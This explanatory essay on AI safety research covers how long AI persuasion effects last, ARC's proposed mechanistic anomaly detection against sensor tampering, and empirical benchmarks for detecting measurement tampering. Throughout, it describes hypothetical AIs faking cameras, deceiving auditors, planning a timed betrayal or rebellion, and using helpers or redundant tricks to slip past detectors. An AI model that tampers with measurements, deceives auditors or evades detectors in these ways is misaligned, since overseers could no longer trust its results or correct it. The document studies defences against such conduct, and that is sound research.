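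More encouragingly, the effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the political issues a second time, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, an AI had raised almost 15 pence more for Save the Children than professional canvassers had, for every pound that people could give. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

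More of the effect remains after a shorter time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the same study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, which suggests that a ten-second advertisement is a poor way to change someone's life. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is closer to ARC's concern because it deals with moral judgements rather than policy. But its follow-up included only 47 people and took place after 14 to 16 days, which is a short time given that effects on political opinion have mostly disappeared within a year.

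None of these results comes close to showing that a message can determine what someone values five years later, but they leave open what happens when a person talks to the same AI every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the practical consequences may depend on how often people have such conversations. A small effect that lasts for months could add up if the next conversation renews it.

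Participants were also poor at recognizing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated as accurate ones with both persuasion and participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. This supports ARC's assumption that people can't reliably look back at how they reached a conclusion and find the flaw.

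Narrow elicitation would help with false claims, because whether a factual claim is false is usually a plain question that an honest AI could answer. A tampering detector wouldn't help, because the transcript accurately records what the AI wrote. But narrow elicitation would miss an AI that chose 37 true claims because together they would lead a particular reader to the conclusion it wanted, since an honest answer about each claim would be that it was true.

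## Telling tampering apart from new but honest solutions

A tampering detector can miss a fake or reject an honest success, and it is easy to reduce one kind of mistake by allowing more of the other. The vault's owners could catch every fake by refusing any plan that keeps the diamond on camera in an unfamiliar way, but their AI could then only repeat old defences. If a robber arrived with a new kind of drill, every plan that would stop him might be unfamiliar, so the owners would refuse them all and lose the diamond.

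People want capable AI largely to do things nobody has done before, so a detector this strict would provide safety only by making the AI much less useful. A better detector has to distinguish a new way of faking a result from a new way of achieving it. In 2022, ARC proposed a specific test for abnormal causes and explained in the same document why the test might confuse the two.

### A test that assumes the worst

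Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outliers in how a model reaches its output instead of in the output. Mark Xu explained it on AXRP by comparing it to a factory that can catch bad widgets without knowing what makes them bad, by measuring each one and rejecting any that is far from the average.

The method starts from the explanation of the model's forecasts on trusted data, which ARC doesn't expect to consist of a single reason. A messy model might contain a thousand separate rules of thumb for predicting that an image won't change. Some of the reasons may also be bad, and nobody has labelled which ones. Even if nobody tampered with anything in the trusted cases, the predictor may have given tampering a small probability, and a full explanation of its forecasts would include that.

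ARC's test deals with the missing labels by assuming the worst. In the simplest version there are *N* reasons that never operate together, and reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the good-looking results on trusted data. The test then works like this:

1. The developers prepare the trusted data so carefully that they are confident all the bad reasons together account for at most a small share ε of the good-looking results.
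2. They call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if its shares add up to at least (1 − ε) of the total. The set of all the truly good reasons must be one of these, but they don't know which one.
3. For a new case in which the diamond looks safe, they work out how much of that result each plausibly good set explains. The smallest of these amounts is the score.
4. If the score is low, they assume that the diamond looks safe for an abnormal reason, and they choose another plan.

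Suppose the owners set ε at 0.01 and find four reasons, with these invented shares:

| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases | Total share without it | Score of a new case that depends on it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody came near the vault | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| The locked door kept a robber out | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| A guard stopped a robber | 0.095 | 0.905 | 1 |
| The cameras repeated an old recording | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0 |

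A plausibly good set has to reach 0.99. The owners can leave out the old recording and still have 0.995, but leaving out any other reason takes them below 0.99. So there are two plausibly good sets, one with all four reasons and one without the recording. Both sets explain a case in which the guard stopped a robber, but only the full set explains a case in which the cameras repeated an old recording, so the recording case scores 0 and the test flags it. If a result depended 70% on the locked door and 30% on the recording, it would score 0.7.

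This calculation doesn't use the fact that the fourth reason is tampering, so the test would also flag a guard dog that had saved the diamond in 0.5% of the trusted cases.

The test works only if a set includes or leaves out whole reasons, like terms in a sum. If a set could be made of individual cases, there would always be one that covered 99% of the trusted data but left out the new case, so the test would flag everything. Real explanations don't divide this neatly, but ARC was "quite optimistic" that the same idea would extend to more general explanations.

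Charlie Steiner suspected that the detector would amount to a second AI, which might need a third AI to check it. Christiano replied in the comments on ARC's proposal that the detector doesn't involve a second AI. It searches for an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data, and then for a part of that explanation that covers almost all of the behaviour but not the new case. In both searches, a program can verify an answer far more easily than it can find one, so developers don't have to trust whatever does the search.

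That makes an alarm easy to verify, but a clean result is harder to verify. If the search stops before it reaches the set that leaves the new case unexplained, the score is too high and a fake goes undetected.

### Rare reasons

Now suppose the owners find 200 honest reasons, each with a share of 0.005, and keep ε at 0.01. Removing any one reason leaves 0.995, which is above the limit, so a new case that depends on any single reason scores 0. The test therefore flags every success, including those that work exactly as they did in the trusted cases. With the four reasons in the table, it flagged none of the honest successes.

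In ARC's extreme example, ε is one in a billion and the predictor has a billion equally important kinds of reason to expect objects to stay where they are. ARC considers such false alarms "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable" and offers two ways to reduce them.

One way to remove the false alarms is to make ε smaller. At 0.004, a plausibly good set must reach 0.996, so it can't leave out any of the 200 reasons. But the owners can lower ε only if their trusted data are clean enough. If tampering accounted for 0.005 of the good-looking results in the table above, then with an ε of 0.004 every plausibly good set would have to include tampering, and the test would accept it. Tampering, in total, must therefore be rarer in the trusted data than the rarest honest reason the owners want to keep.

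The other is to have the AI produce a range of plans that rely on the reasons in roughly their usual proportions. If the plans are spread evenly over the 200 reasons, a plausibly good set can leave out at most two of them, so it explains at least 99% of the range. An AI that always relied on one rare trick would still stand out. This works for routine protection, but not when a particular robber requires a specific defence.

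Xu also worries little about false alarms when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. He considers a detector that has seen a million clean cases and flags anything it has not seen before. He expects roughly one false alarm in a million new cases, because anything much more common would already have turned up.

That is right for any single kind of event, but the chances of many rare kinds add up. If there were a million kinds of event, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any given case, about 37% of them would still be missing after a million cases, and the detector would flag more than a third of what came next. On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised a similar difficulty with the example of an AI journalist. News always involves new events, and an attempted coup that its leader abandons after a day may have no precedent in a million stories.

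Xu answered that the reasons are much broader than the events. A model that has learned to add uses the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen. The AI journalist would likewise cover a new event by looking at what happened, describing it and sending in the story. The detector should raise an alarm only if the AI started working differently, such as by making the story up out of loyalty to one side. Whether the detector is usable therefore depends on how broadly it groups a model's reasoning. Xu conceded that his account of this was "vague" and "handwavy".

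### A clever defence looks like a trick

The false alarms become much worse when the AI has to do something new. ARC lists three ways the diamond can look safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contain hardly any robberies, the defence and the tampering are both rare.

In an invented example, nobody attempts a robbery in 99.5% of the good-looking trusted cases, a clever defence accounts for 0.3% and tampering for 0.2%. With ε at 0.01, the owners can leave both rare reasons out of their explanation and still account for 99.5% of the cases. A new case then scores 0 whether it depends on the defence or on tampering, so the anomaly detection "may work too well", as ARC puts it.

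The owners could stage robberies until clever defences made up 40% of the trusted cases, and the test would then accept those defences. But this helps only with defences that somebody has already seen working, because a defence that the AI invents later won't appear in the trusted data.

The same problem arises when the detector looks for a planned betrayal, like that of the bookkeeper who waited for sole access to the account. In Xu's version, an AI checks every day whether it is day 50, and plans to kill everyone when it is. Training covers only the first 40 days, so the answer is always no during training. On day 50 it changes to yes, and the detector can raise an alarm.

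But a rule that flags every such change also flags harmless ones. Xu gives the example of an AI that has only seen dates before 2023. When it first sees the date 2024, something that was always true in training becomes false, as also happened on day 50.

His sharpest example of the difficulty is a meteor about to hit the Earth. People would want an AI to do something drastic and unprecedented to deflect it. Another AI might see the same meteor, decide that the humans will be distracted, and start a rebellion. Both AIs would be responding to a new situation with a new plan, but only the rebellion would be a disaster.

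### When unusual reasons are the point

Vaniver, a reader commenting on ARC's proposal, argued that the problem is central because "wanting to do things for unusual reasons" is the typical important case. Keeping a diamond where it is means preserving a familiar state. But if people ask an AI for a drug to cure a cancer that nobody can yet cure, they have no earlier cures to compare it with, so they can't require that the drug work for the normal reason.

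Vaniver also suggested a partial solution. The answer to "is the patient healthy?" might still have a normal reason, even if the cure has none. This might not work for something like the design of a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy.

Christiano accepted the distinction, replying that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not remain healthy for that reason. Xu similarly wants the diamond in the vault to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be there "for any reason". The AI could have kept it there by building a wall or, in Filan's example, by beating the devil at chess with the diamond as the stake.

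This answer covers many new solutions, because new methods often produce familiar results. A patient cured by an unknown method still walks, eats and has normal blood tests. Even a Dyson sphere might deliver its energy to an ordinary meter. Nobody has a trusted set of working Dyson spheres, though, so the owners could check the energy they receive but not whether the structure is sound.

ARC also gives reasons to use the approach even if it rejects some new methods. The restriction wouldn't necessarily limit an AI to human performance, because the AI could still do things that no human could understand, as long as the picture of the diamond came about in the usual way. And when the worry is that an AI will turn against people, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for closer human review. That is reasonable if such situations are rare and can wait for a review, but the meteor,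 though rare, leaves little time for one.

ARC's most important reason is that the problem may be fixable. Christiano told Vaniver, though, that he was more confident about the choice of research topic than about any particular fix. He doubted that anyone could say much about new situations before solving the easier case where the world stays the same.

### Finding the diamond behind two sensors

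A test that accepts any reason for the diamond being there must examine only the causal steps from the diamond to the picture. Xu first suggested leaving the AI's planner out of the test. The owners would feed the planner's proposed action to the predictor and ask only why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond.

Filan objected that a trained network may not divide neatly into a planner and an evaluator. Xu himself did not find this version of the hope particularly plausible. He also agreed that winning a chess game is probably a different mechanism from building a wall, even if one considers only the action's consequences.

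ARC acknowledges that if the owners define "the diamond is safe" as the normal reason for one sensor's reading, the definition can't identify which stage on the path to that reading is the diamond. It proposes using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and tracing both readings back to the first point where their histories meet. That point is the diamond sitting safely on its plate, both when nobody tries to steal it and when a new defence saves it. If somebody tampers with each sensor separately, the histories don't meet there.

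Xu illustrated the idea on AXRP with a numerical example involving a camera and a scale. Suppose a diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports one half of the time. If the two readings were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in 25% of cases. Instead, both do so in 50%, because the same diamond causes both readings. An explanation of the training data has to account for this extra agreement, and it can do so only by including the diamond.

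The sensors also make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor wrongly reports a diamond in 1% of the cases where there is none, and that these errors are independent. Both sensors are then wrong in one in 10,000 of those cases, or one in 20,000 of all cases. An explanation can leave out this coincidence and still account for more than 99.9% of the cases in which both report a diamond.

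ARC's test therefore also requires the reasons that the owners keep to explain each sensor's reading separately in the new case. Those reasons must still explain nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on trusted data. Among the sets of reasons that meet both conditions, the owners look for the one that explains the least of the agreement in the new case.

Suppose a clever new defence protects the diamond. To explain why the camera shows a diamond, the owners have to keep the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. To explain the trusted data, they also have to keep the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors. Together these links explain why the sensors agree in the new case, so the test accepts the defence.

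Suppose a robber fakes the camera's picture and puts a weight on the plate. The owners have to keep the links from his tampering to each reading. But they leave out the link from his tampering to the agreement between the readings, because such coincidences played almost no part in the trusted data. Without that link, the agreement has no explanation, so the test flags the case.

| Why both sensors look good | Original test | Test with the added requirement |
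|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal the diamond | Accepts | Accepts |
| A new defence kept the diamond safe | May reject | Accepts |
| Somebody tampered with each sensor | Rejects | Rejects |

This sounds absurd, as Xu admitted, because something that explains why the camera shows a diamond and why the scale registers one seems to explain why both do. The method avoids that conclusion by using explanations that don't include all their logical consequences. They contain one term for each sensor's reading and another for the tendency of the two readings to go together, and the owners can drop the last term and keep the others.

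A fake diamond of the right weight is a harder case, because a single object causes both readings, just as the real diamond does. If the predictor represents the fake separately from a real diamond, the link from the fake to the agreement between the readings is new, and the owners can leave that link out. But the fake uses the same link as the real diamond, and passes, if the predictor only represents "something diamond-like on the plate". More kinds of sensor would make a fake less likely to pass, and ARC points out that the real world has a far richer set of relationships than a camera and a plate.

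ARC thought this was plausible for cumulant propagation, a simple kind of explanation that estimates what a network will do by carrying averages and correlations from one layer to the next. But whether it works depends on details of explanations that ARC had not settled, so ARC mostly put the idea aside until it could settle them.

### Tampering that stops halfway

Matolcsi, who criticised ARC's programme in 2025, describes a different remedy that ARC favoured by the time he left the organisation. It relies on the fact that tampering has to be complete to be convincing. If an AI fakes only the first of two cameras, that camera shows a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. If the AI honestly defends the vault but does only half the job, perhaps by never locking the door, the robber may get the diamond, but both cameras then show that it is gone. Redwood's researchers also base some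 of their hopes on this difference.

The owners could test a proposed plan for tampering by removing some of its steps and using the predictor to forecast what the cameras would show. They would repeat this with other steps removed, and reject the full plan if the predicted footage from different cameras conflicted for any partial plan.

This has a great advantage over the original test because it doesn't depend on whether a plan resembles anything in the trusted data. The AI can use a defence nobody has seen before, as long as doing half of it leaves the cameras in agreement.

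Matolcsi calls the idea clever and thinks it may be useful in some cases, but he has several objections. One is that a plan's steps may have too many subsets to search through. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion, and each further step doubles the number. He isn't very worried about this, since he expects some efficient search would work.

He is probably right about simple tampering. If the plan fakes each of the two cameras with a separate step, and the owners keep or remove each step at random, half of the trials leave exactly one camera faked. Ten trials would miss the tampering only about once in 1,000 times. But suppose the plan fakes each camera in ten independent ways. A trial then reveals the problem only if it removes all ten fakes from one camera and leaves at least one on the other, which happens about once in 500 trials. An AI whose plans have to pass the test would be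 under pressure to find plans like that.

It may also be unclear what removing a step means. The AI may write its plans in a code that no person understands, and deleting half of the code might produce nonsense. Matolcsi expects that crude deletions would still reveal some tampering. He is also enthusiastic about adding noise to a model's internal activity to see whether signs of deception emerge, which researchers sometimes call "getting the AI drunk". But neither method requires ARC's explanations, and he felt that ARC had added the idea of removing steps as an afterthought, once it realised that its original proposal fails in unfamiliar situations.

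### Hired hands and outside attackers

The halfway test is less reliable when the AI gets someone else to do the tampering. Suppose it pays a crew to fake both cameras. If the owners remove the payment from the AI's plan, the crew stays home and both cameras show the theft. Otherwise, the crew fakes both. No partial version of the AI's own plan leaves just one camera faked, so the test doesn't detect the tampering. The same is true if the AI builds another AI to fake the cameras.

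As Matolcsi understands it, ARC would remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation of why both cameras show a diamond would include, as separate facts, that the crew will fake the first camera and that it will fake the second. Removing either one would make the predicted pictures conflict.

He could never work out how the test would treat an honest plan. An honest defence succeeds partly because gravity stays constant. He doesn't know whether removing that fact from the explanation would make the predicted picture inconsistent. If it did, the test would reject the honest plan too.

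He raised a related worry about explanations that appeal to purpose. If the vault's AI hires people or designs a new AI, saying that these helpers pursued the goal they were given explains the result whether they guarded the diamond or faked the footage. Christiano agreed in 2026, writing that when an AI builds another AI to do a job, neither people nor the AI that built it will be sure the new one is aligned. ARC would try to give the builder good alignment techniques, as it does for human researchers, but it doesn't promise that every later system will be safe.

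A research programme can fairly set that limit, but it matters for the claim that detecting tampering is enough. An AI that can spend money or write software can nearly always act through somebody else, so its owners would have to restrict its use of helpers or monitor them too.

An outside attacker causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake both cameras, while the AI honestly protects all three. If we remove the AI's steps for protecting the diamond and the second camera, the first camera still works and shows an empty pedestal, while the second shows the robber's fake picture of a diamond. The cameras contradict each other, so the test rejects an honest plan.

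According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no proposed solution. Redwood's researchers concede the same about their own version, which can't distinguish between an AI protecting the sensors from an attacker and someone successfully tampering with them. The problem is an ordinary one, since a robber covering the camera with a photograph is one of the threats the vault's AI is supposed to stop. The test with two sensors would probably work better here, because the diamond still causes the readings to agree.

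### How strange is too strange

Matolcsi doubts that any boundary drawn from examples could separate all tampering from all honest success. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of microscopic robots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the attackers down, and the diamond drops back into place before it can leave the vault. No trusted case involved such machines or the physics behind them. He finds it hard to believe that a detector could accept this as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still reject a tampered camera.

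ARC's researchers agreed with Matolcsi that a detector based only on trusted examples would raise false alarms in outlandish cases like this. They disagreed about how outlandish a case has to be to trigger one. Matolcsi feared constant false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drilling machine, while others expected the detector to tolerate much larger differences.

He wasn't sure this was a real disagreement, because nobody could count the alarms without a working algorithm. The lack of one worries him more than any of his other objections. Researchers have built simpler detectors, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found none that was effective across all models and tasks.

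An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi's series said false alarms were among the objections he found most serious, and added that Christiano still seemed to think they could be overcome. In his 2022 comments on ARC's proposal, Christiano had listed problems that might have no solution, including how to limit the number of partial explanations so that the detector doesn't raise false alarms.

Even with a good definition of a reason, it might take too much computation to tell two reasons apart. The best example the Alignment Research Center has found comes from number theory. The Fermat test for whether a number *n* is prime is to pick a random smaller number *a* and check whether *a*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail within a few tries, but rare ones called Carmichael numbers pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561,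 which is 3 × 11 × 17.

A number can therefore pass the test because it is prime or through a kind of coincidence, and the result looks the same either way. If no quick method could separate primes from Carmichael numbers, tampering might be just as hard to separate from honest success. But a small change to the Fermat test catches Carmichael numbers too. Christiano wrote in 2022 that in every case he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient method could distinguish them. He had no general explanation for this and asked for counterexamples. The pattern is encouraging, but mathematicians had centuries to study prime numbers, and an AI might actively try to avoid detection.

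ARC has since shifted its effort to other work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one of ARC's researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". Its author reports that many colleagues are still optimistic about it, but nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't say how the method would work and doesn't have the impression that anyone else at ARC can.

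ARC's main plan is now to estimate from a model's inner workings how often it will cause a catastrophe, and then to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Christiano's 2026 example is estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. An attempted takeover would raise that probability, but an honest solution such as a new drill or a swarm of tiny robots wouldn't raise it merely by being new. However, the estimate would stay low for a takeover hidden so well that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano accepts that to catch such a takeover, ARC would have to return to the harder problem of identifying what causes the observations.

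## What the experiments on tampering detection found

The detectors that researchers have tested are much simpler than the ones ARC hopes for. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test how well detectors separate real positives from fake ones. The researchers, rather than an AI, created the mismatches between measurements and outcomes in these datasets. They then tried to turn a language model that predicts the measurements into a detector of fake positives.

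For each dataset, the experiments used the smallest model that could predict its measurements reasonably well. These models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

### A vault made of code

One of the datasets turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" runs some code, then a "robber" runs some more, and three measurements follow. They check whether the shiniest item has a shine of 5, whether the hardest item has a hardness of 5, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The outcome is good if a diamond is still in the list. Here is one example of each kind of positive:

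| | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds a piece of shiny glass after the diamond | Puts a rock as hard as a diamond in front of it, and rewrites the shine check and the printout to give good results whatever the list contains |
| Robber | Takes the last item, which is the glass | Takes the last item, which is the diamond |
| Three measurements | All good | All good |
| Diamond still there? | Yes | No |

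The model's input includes the program but not the measurement results. To predict those results in the second example, the model has to detect the rewritten checks, so its internal activity may contain the information a tampering detector needs.

Roger and colleagues wrote templates for 29 easy kinds of action, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 harder kinds. The trusted set contains 5,000 programs made only from easy actions. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs that can use both. Of these, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three bad measurements and 15% have a mixture. During training, the detector gets no information about which positives are fake.

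### Stories, edited texts and unit tests

For another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story gives the AI's plan and stops before the result. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and reading the transaction records. GPT-4 also labels each story by whether the money would really be in the account. In one fake positive, the AI plans to copy the bank's website, email the auditor a false address for it, and prepare a synthetic voice for each of its invented customers.

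The trusted stories are simple and use plain English. In the untrusted ones, an AI may really make its money by hacking or identity theft. A successful theft can count as a real positive because all that matters is whether the money is there, so a detector can't just look for words associated with crime.

The third dataset consists of texts with instructions for editing them. If a text meets a condition, such as containing an example, the editor must add expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The measurements check whether the edited text has these three features, and the detector has to determine whether the original text met the condition. In a fake positive, the original text did not meet the condition, but other instructions led to similar edits.

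The last dataset contains computer programs, each with a description of its purpose and five to ten unit tests. A simplified example is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, and still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer.

Nobody has altered the tests in that example. Their results are accurate, and including 1 + 2 would have exposed the error. The problem is that the tests miss a case, so a detector could do badly on this example and still be good at recognising tampering.

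A later reviewer of the benchmark made the more general criticism that Redwood doesn't clearly distinguish measurement tampering from other ways of gaming a reward. Redwood allows measurement tampering to count as either specification gaming (scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend) or reward tampering, depending on how one defines the reward. The reviewer asked how measurement tampering then differs from specification gaming in general, and in what sense the measurements are robust.

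The reviewer also found some of the tasks especially convoluted, and thought that simpler ones would probably have helped the benchmark be more widely used. Only two papers had cited it by then. The criticism seems fair for the edited texts and the unit tests, but weaker for the vault and the stories, in which someone actually interferes with a measurement. Roger and colleagues themselves consider the texts and unit tests considerably less realistic in one respect, because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. For example, if a function passes three tests and fails two, the most likely explanation is an ordinary bug.

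### How the detectors work

The main methods start with a model that has learned to predict each measurement, and also whether all of them will be good. The best method overall, probing for evidence of tampering, adds a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It works like this:

1. Collect the trusted examples.
2. Collect the untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree, since something has probably interfered with at least one of them.
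3. Train the probe to tell these two groups apart, leaving out all other examples.
4. Apply it to new cases in which every measurement is good, and treat those that resemble the second group as suspicious.

In the vault data, this means comparing 5,000 trusted programs with about 3,000 programs whose measurements disagree. None of these examples is labelled as complete tampering, so the probe relies on complete tampering looking much like partial tampering inside the model.

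Exclusion fine-tuning instead retrains the model so that its prediction that all measurements will be good depends on whether the diamond is there. Suppose the model detects whether the diamond is there and separately detects tricks such as a rewritten shine check. It needs both to predict the untrusted data, because either the diamond or a full set of tricks can make every measurement good.

The method therefore retrains the overall forecast without the untrusted examples in which all measurements are good, but still trains the forecasts of individual measurements on all the data. In the examples left for the overall forecast, only the diamond produces a full set of good measurements. The retraining is meant to make the model stop using the tricks for this forecast and keep using the diamond.

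Roger and colleagues compared these methods with simple baselines, such as training a model only on the trusted set and hoping it learns to look for the diamond. They also trained models on the true answers, which overseers wouldn't have in practice, to estimate the best result a detector could achieve.

Each detector's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive as more genuine than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The score doesn't depend on how suspicious a case must look before the detector raises an alarm.

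### What worked on Redwood's data

On the vault data, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A "dirtiness" probe, trained to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives of both kinds, scored 0.91. The results on the four datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Model size (parameters) | Score for predicting measurements | Against the simple baselines | Against training on the true answers |
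|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 350 million | 0.93–0.97 | Four methods do much better | Close, by one of the paper's two accounts |
| Stories | 1.4 billion | 0.91–0.92 | Three kinds of probe do better, but exclusion fine-tuning does poorly | Well short of a nearly perfect score |
| Edited texts | 7 billion | 0.75–0.84 | The probe for evidence of tampering does notably better | Well short |
| Unit tests | 2 billion | 0.77–0.80 | No method does significantly better | Far short |

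Roger and colleagues describe the vault results inconsistently. In their summary of the datasets, they write that four methods came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their discussion of the vault, they write that none did. It's safer to rely on the scores. A detector that scores 0.93 ranks a fake above a real positive in 7% of comparisons, on data that its developers consider their least realistic.

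On the stories, some simple baselines scored well below 0.5, so they rated fakes as more genuine than real successes. A model that learns from simple, trusted cases can therefore rank harder ones in the wrong order.

The scores also don't show that a method works for the reason its designers had in mind. When the researchers removed the part of exclusion fine-tuning that trains individual forecasts, it scored 0.90 on the vault, about the same as the full method. They concluded that their explanation of the method probably doesn't account for its success.

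The researchers also disguised the vault programs by replacing Python's keywords, symbols and other common words with randomly chosen letters. The detectors did about as well as before. This suggests that the models were mostly relying on patterns in the generated programs rather than on their earlier training on Python. Such patterns might not exist in another setting.

In a more encouraging test, the detectors did about as well on kinds of action that the researchers had left out of the training data as on familiar ones. This is some evidence that detectors can recognise new tricks. But the same people had written all the templates, so the new tricks may not have been very different from the old ones.

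The most informative failure occurred when the researchers added a note to each story saying whether the auditor's measurements would disagree and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe for evidence of tampering stopped working. The researchers think it may have learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering instead of whether there was any tampering.

Those two questions have the same answer for every example used to train the probe, but different answers for a fake good enough to fool the auditor. The vault owners had the same problem with the human simulator, and it arises here even though the detector doesn't need to converse. Training a whole model from scratch worked much better than training a probe on top of the predictor, and some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95. The note is artificial, but a capable AI that plans to deceive an auditor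 would probably also consider what the auditor will find.

The researchers also removed from the vault test's data any program in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even if the diamond were gone. They thought a diamond detector and a tampering detector could reasonably disagree about such cases, and that either detector would remove the incentive to tamper. Leaving these cases out is a sensible way to get a clear score, but they made up half of the generated data. They resemble a vault whose AI stops a thief while somebody interferes with a camera, a situation that ARC's proposals also have trouble with.

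### Training two classifiers to disagree

In the trusted set, "good" could mean either that the diamond is there or that the measurements look good. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, propose learning both meanings. They train two classifiers to label the trusted cases correctly and to disagree on some of the new ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 new unlabeled cases, and the developers assume that the two meanings differ in at least 100 of them. The method picks the 50 cases in which the first classifier leans most towards "safe" and the second towards "stolen", and the 50 in which they lean most strongly the other way. It trains both classifiers to be more confident about those 100 cases, without forcing them to disagree about the rest, and then repeats the process with the updated classifiers. Ideally, one classifier ends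 up tracking the diamond and the other the measurements.

Daniels and colleagues report "competitive performance" on Redwood's benchmark, even though their method doesn't use the measurements from the untrusted set. This is useful because a detector then doesn't need examples of incomplete tampering.

Someone still has to find out which classifier tracks the diamond. The method generally does this by checking the classifiers against a small number of correctly labelled new cases, but owners who can't recognise tampering may be unable to label even a few. They could instead treat any disagreement between the classifiers as a reason for caution. This requires no labels, but it would also flag some successes that involved no tampering.

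The method's performance also depends on the assumed rate of disagreement. In tests on six other datasets, Daniels and colleagues varied the true rate from 10% to 100%. A version that assumed a rate of at least 50% beat the other methods when that was correct, but did poorly when the true rate was lower. A version that assumed at least 10% did best when the true rate was exactly 10%. Daniels and colleagues offer a way to estimate the rate without labels, but tampering by a deployed AI might be much rarer than the lowest rate they tested.

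### Anomaly detection on "quirky" models

A detector that needs examples of suspicious behaviour may not help the first time an AI misbehaves. Johnston and colleagues at the research organisation EleutherAI tested simple forms of mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't need such examples.

Researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions in two ways. The model should answer as well as it can if the prompt mentions Alice or one of 15 similar characters, and use a faulty rule of thumb if it mentions Bob or one of 15 characters like him. The twelve tasks included arithmetic, the populations of cities, and whether a text is positive or negative in sentiment. The models have no hidden aim, and the researchers know exactly what triggers their odd behaviour.

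In basic training, the researchers trained the detectors only on easy questions from Alice-like characters, then tested them on hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". Adding more names made most tasks harder, many of them much harder.

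One of the simpler detectors records a model's internal activity on trusted questions and measures how far the activity on a new question is from the average, allowing for how much it normally varies. Others estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer, or count features that are active on a new question but never were on a trusted one. For some of the tasks, the scores were:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
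|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The arithmetic results are excellent, but the others vary widely. Some of the low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. On the science task, for instance, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Llama also failed to learn the difference between the two kinds of character on that task. On the sentiment task, however, the average detector was only slightly better than a guess even though Llama did learn the difference.

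The columns for the best detector also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers needed the true labels to identify the best one. Someone without those labels could choose a much worse detector. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a detector based on Mistral's internal activity scored 0.51, while one based on how parts of the network affected the answer scored 0.96.

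Averaged over the tasks, the best detectors that used only trusted data scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. A detector that also used the unlabelled test questions scored 0.94 and 0.79. This detector finds directions in which the model's internal activity varies more on the test questions than on the trusted ones. Rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changed was no better than guessing, and a probe trained on common misconceptions scored only 0.64.

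On Mistral, the detector that scored 0.94 still scored 0.93 on questions where Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work in such cases, but as a result the detector flags many correct answers.

Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may work in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. They compare the detector that studies new, unlabelled data to settings where developers can collect failures as they occur and gradually reduce them. Detectors that have seen only trusted data did worse, and these correspond to the high-stakes problem of catching a failure the first time.

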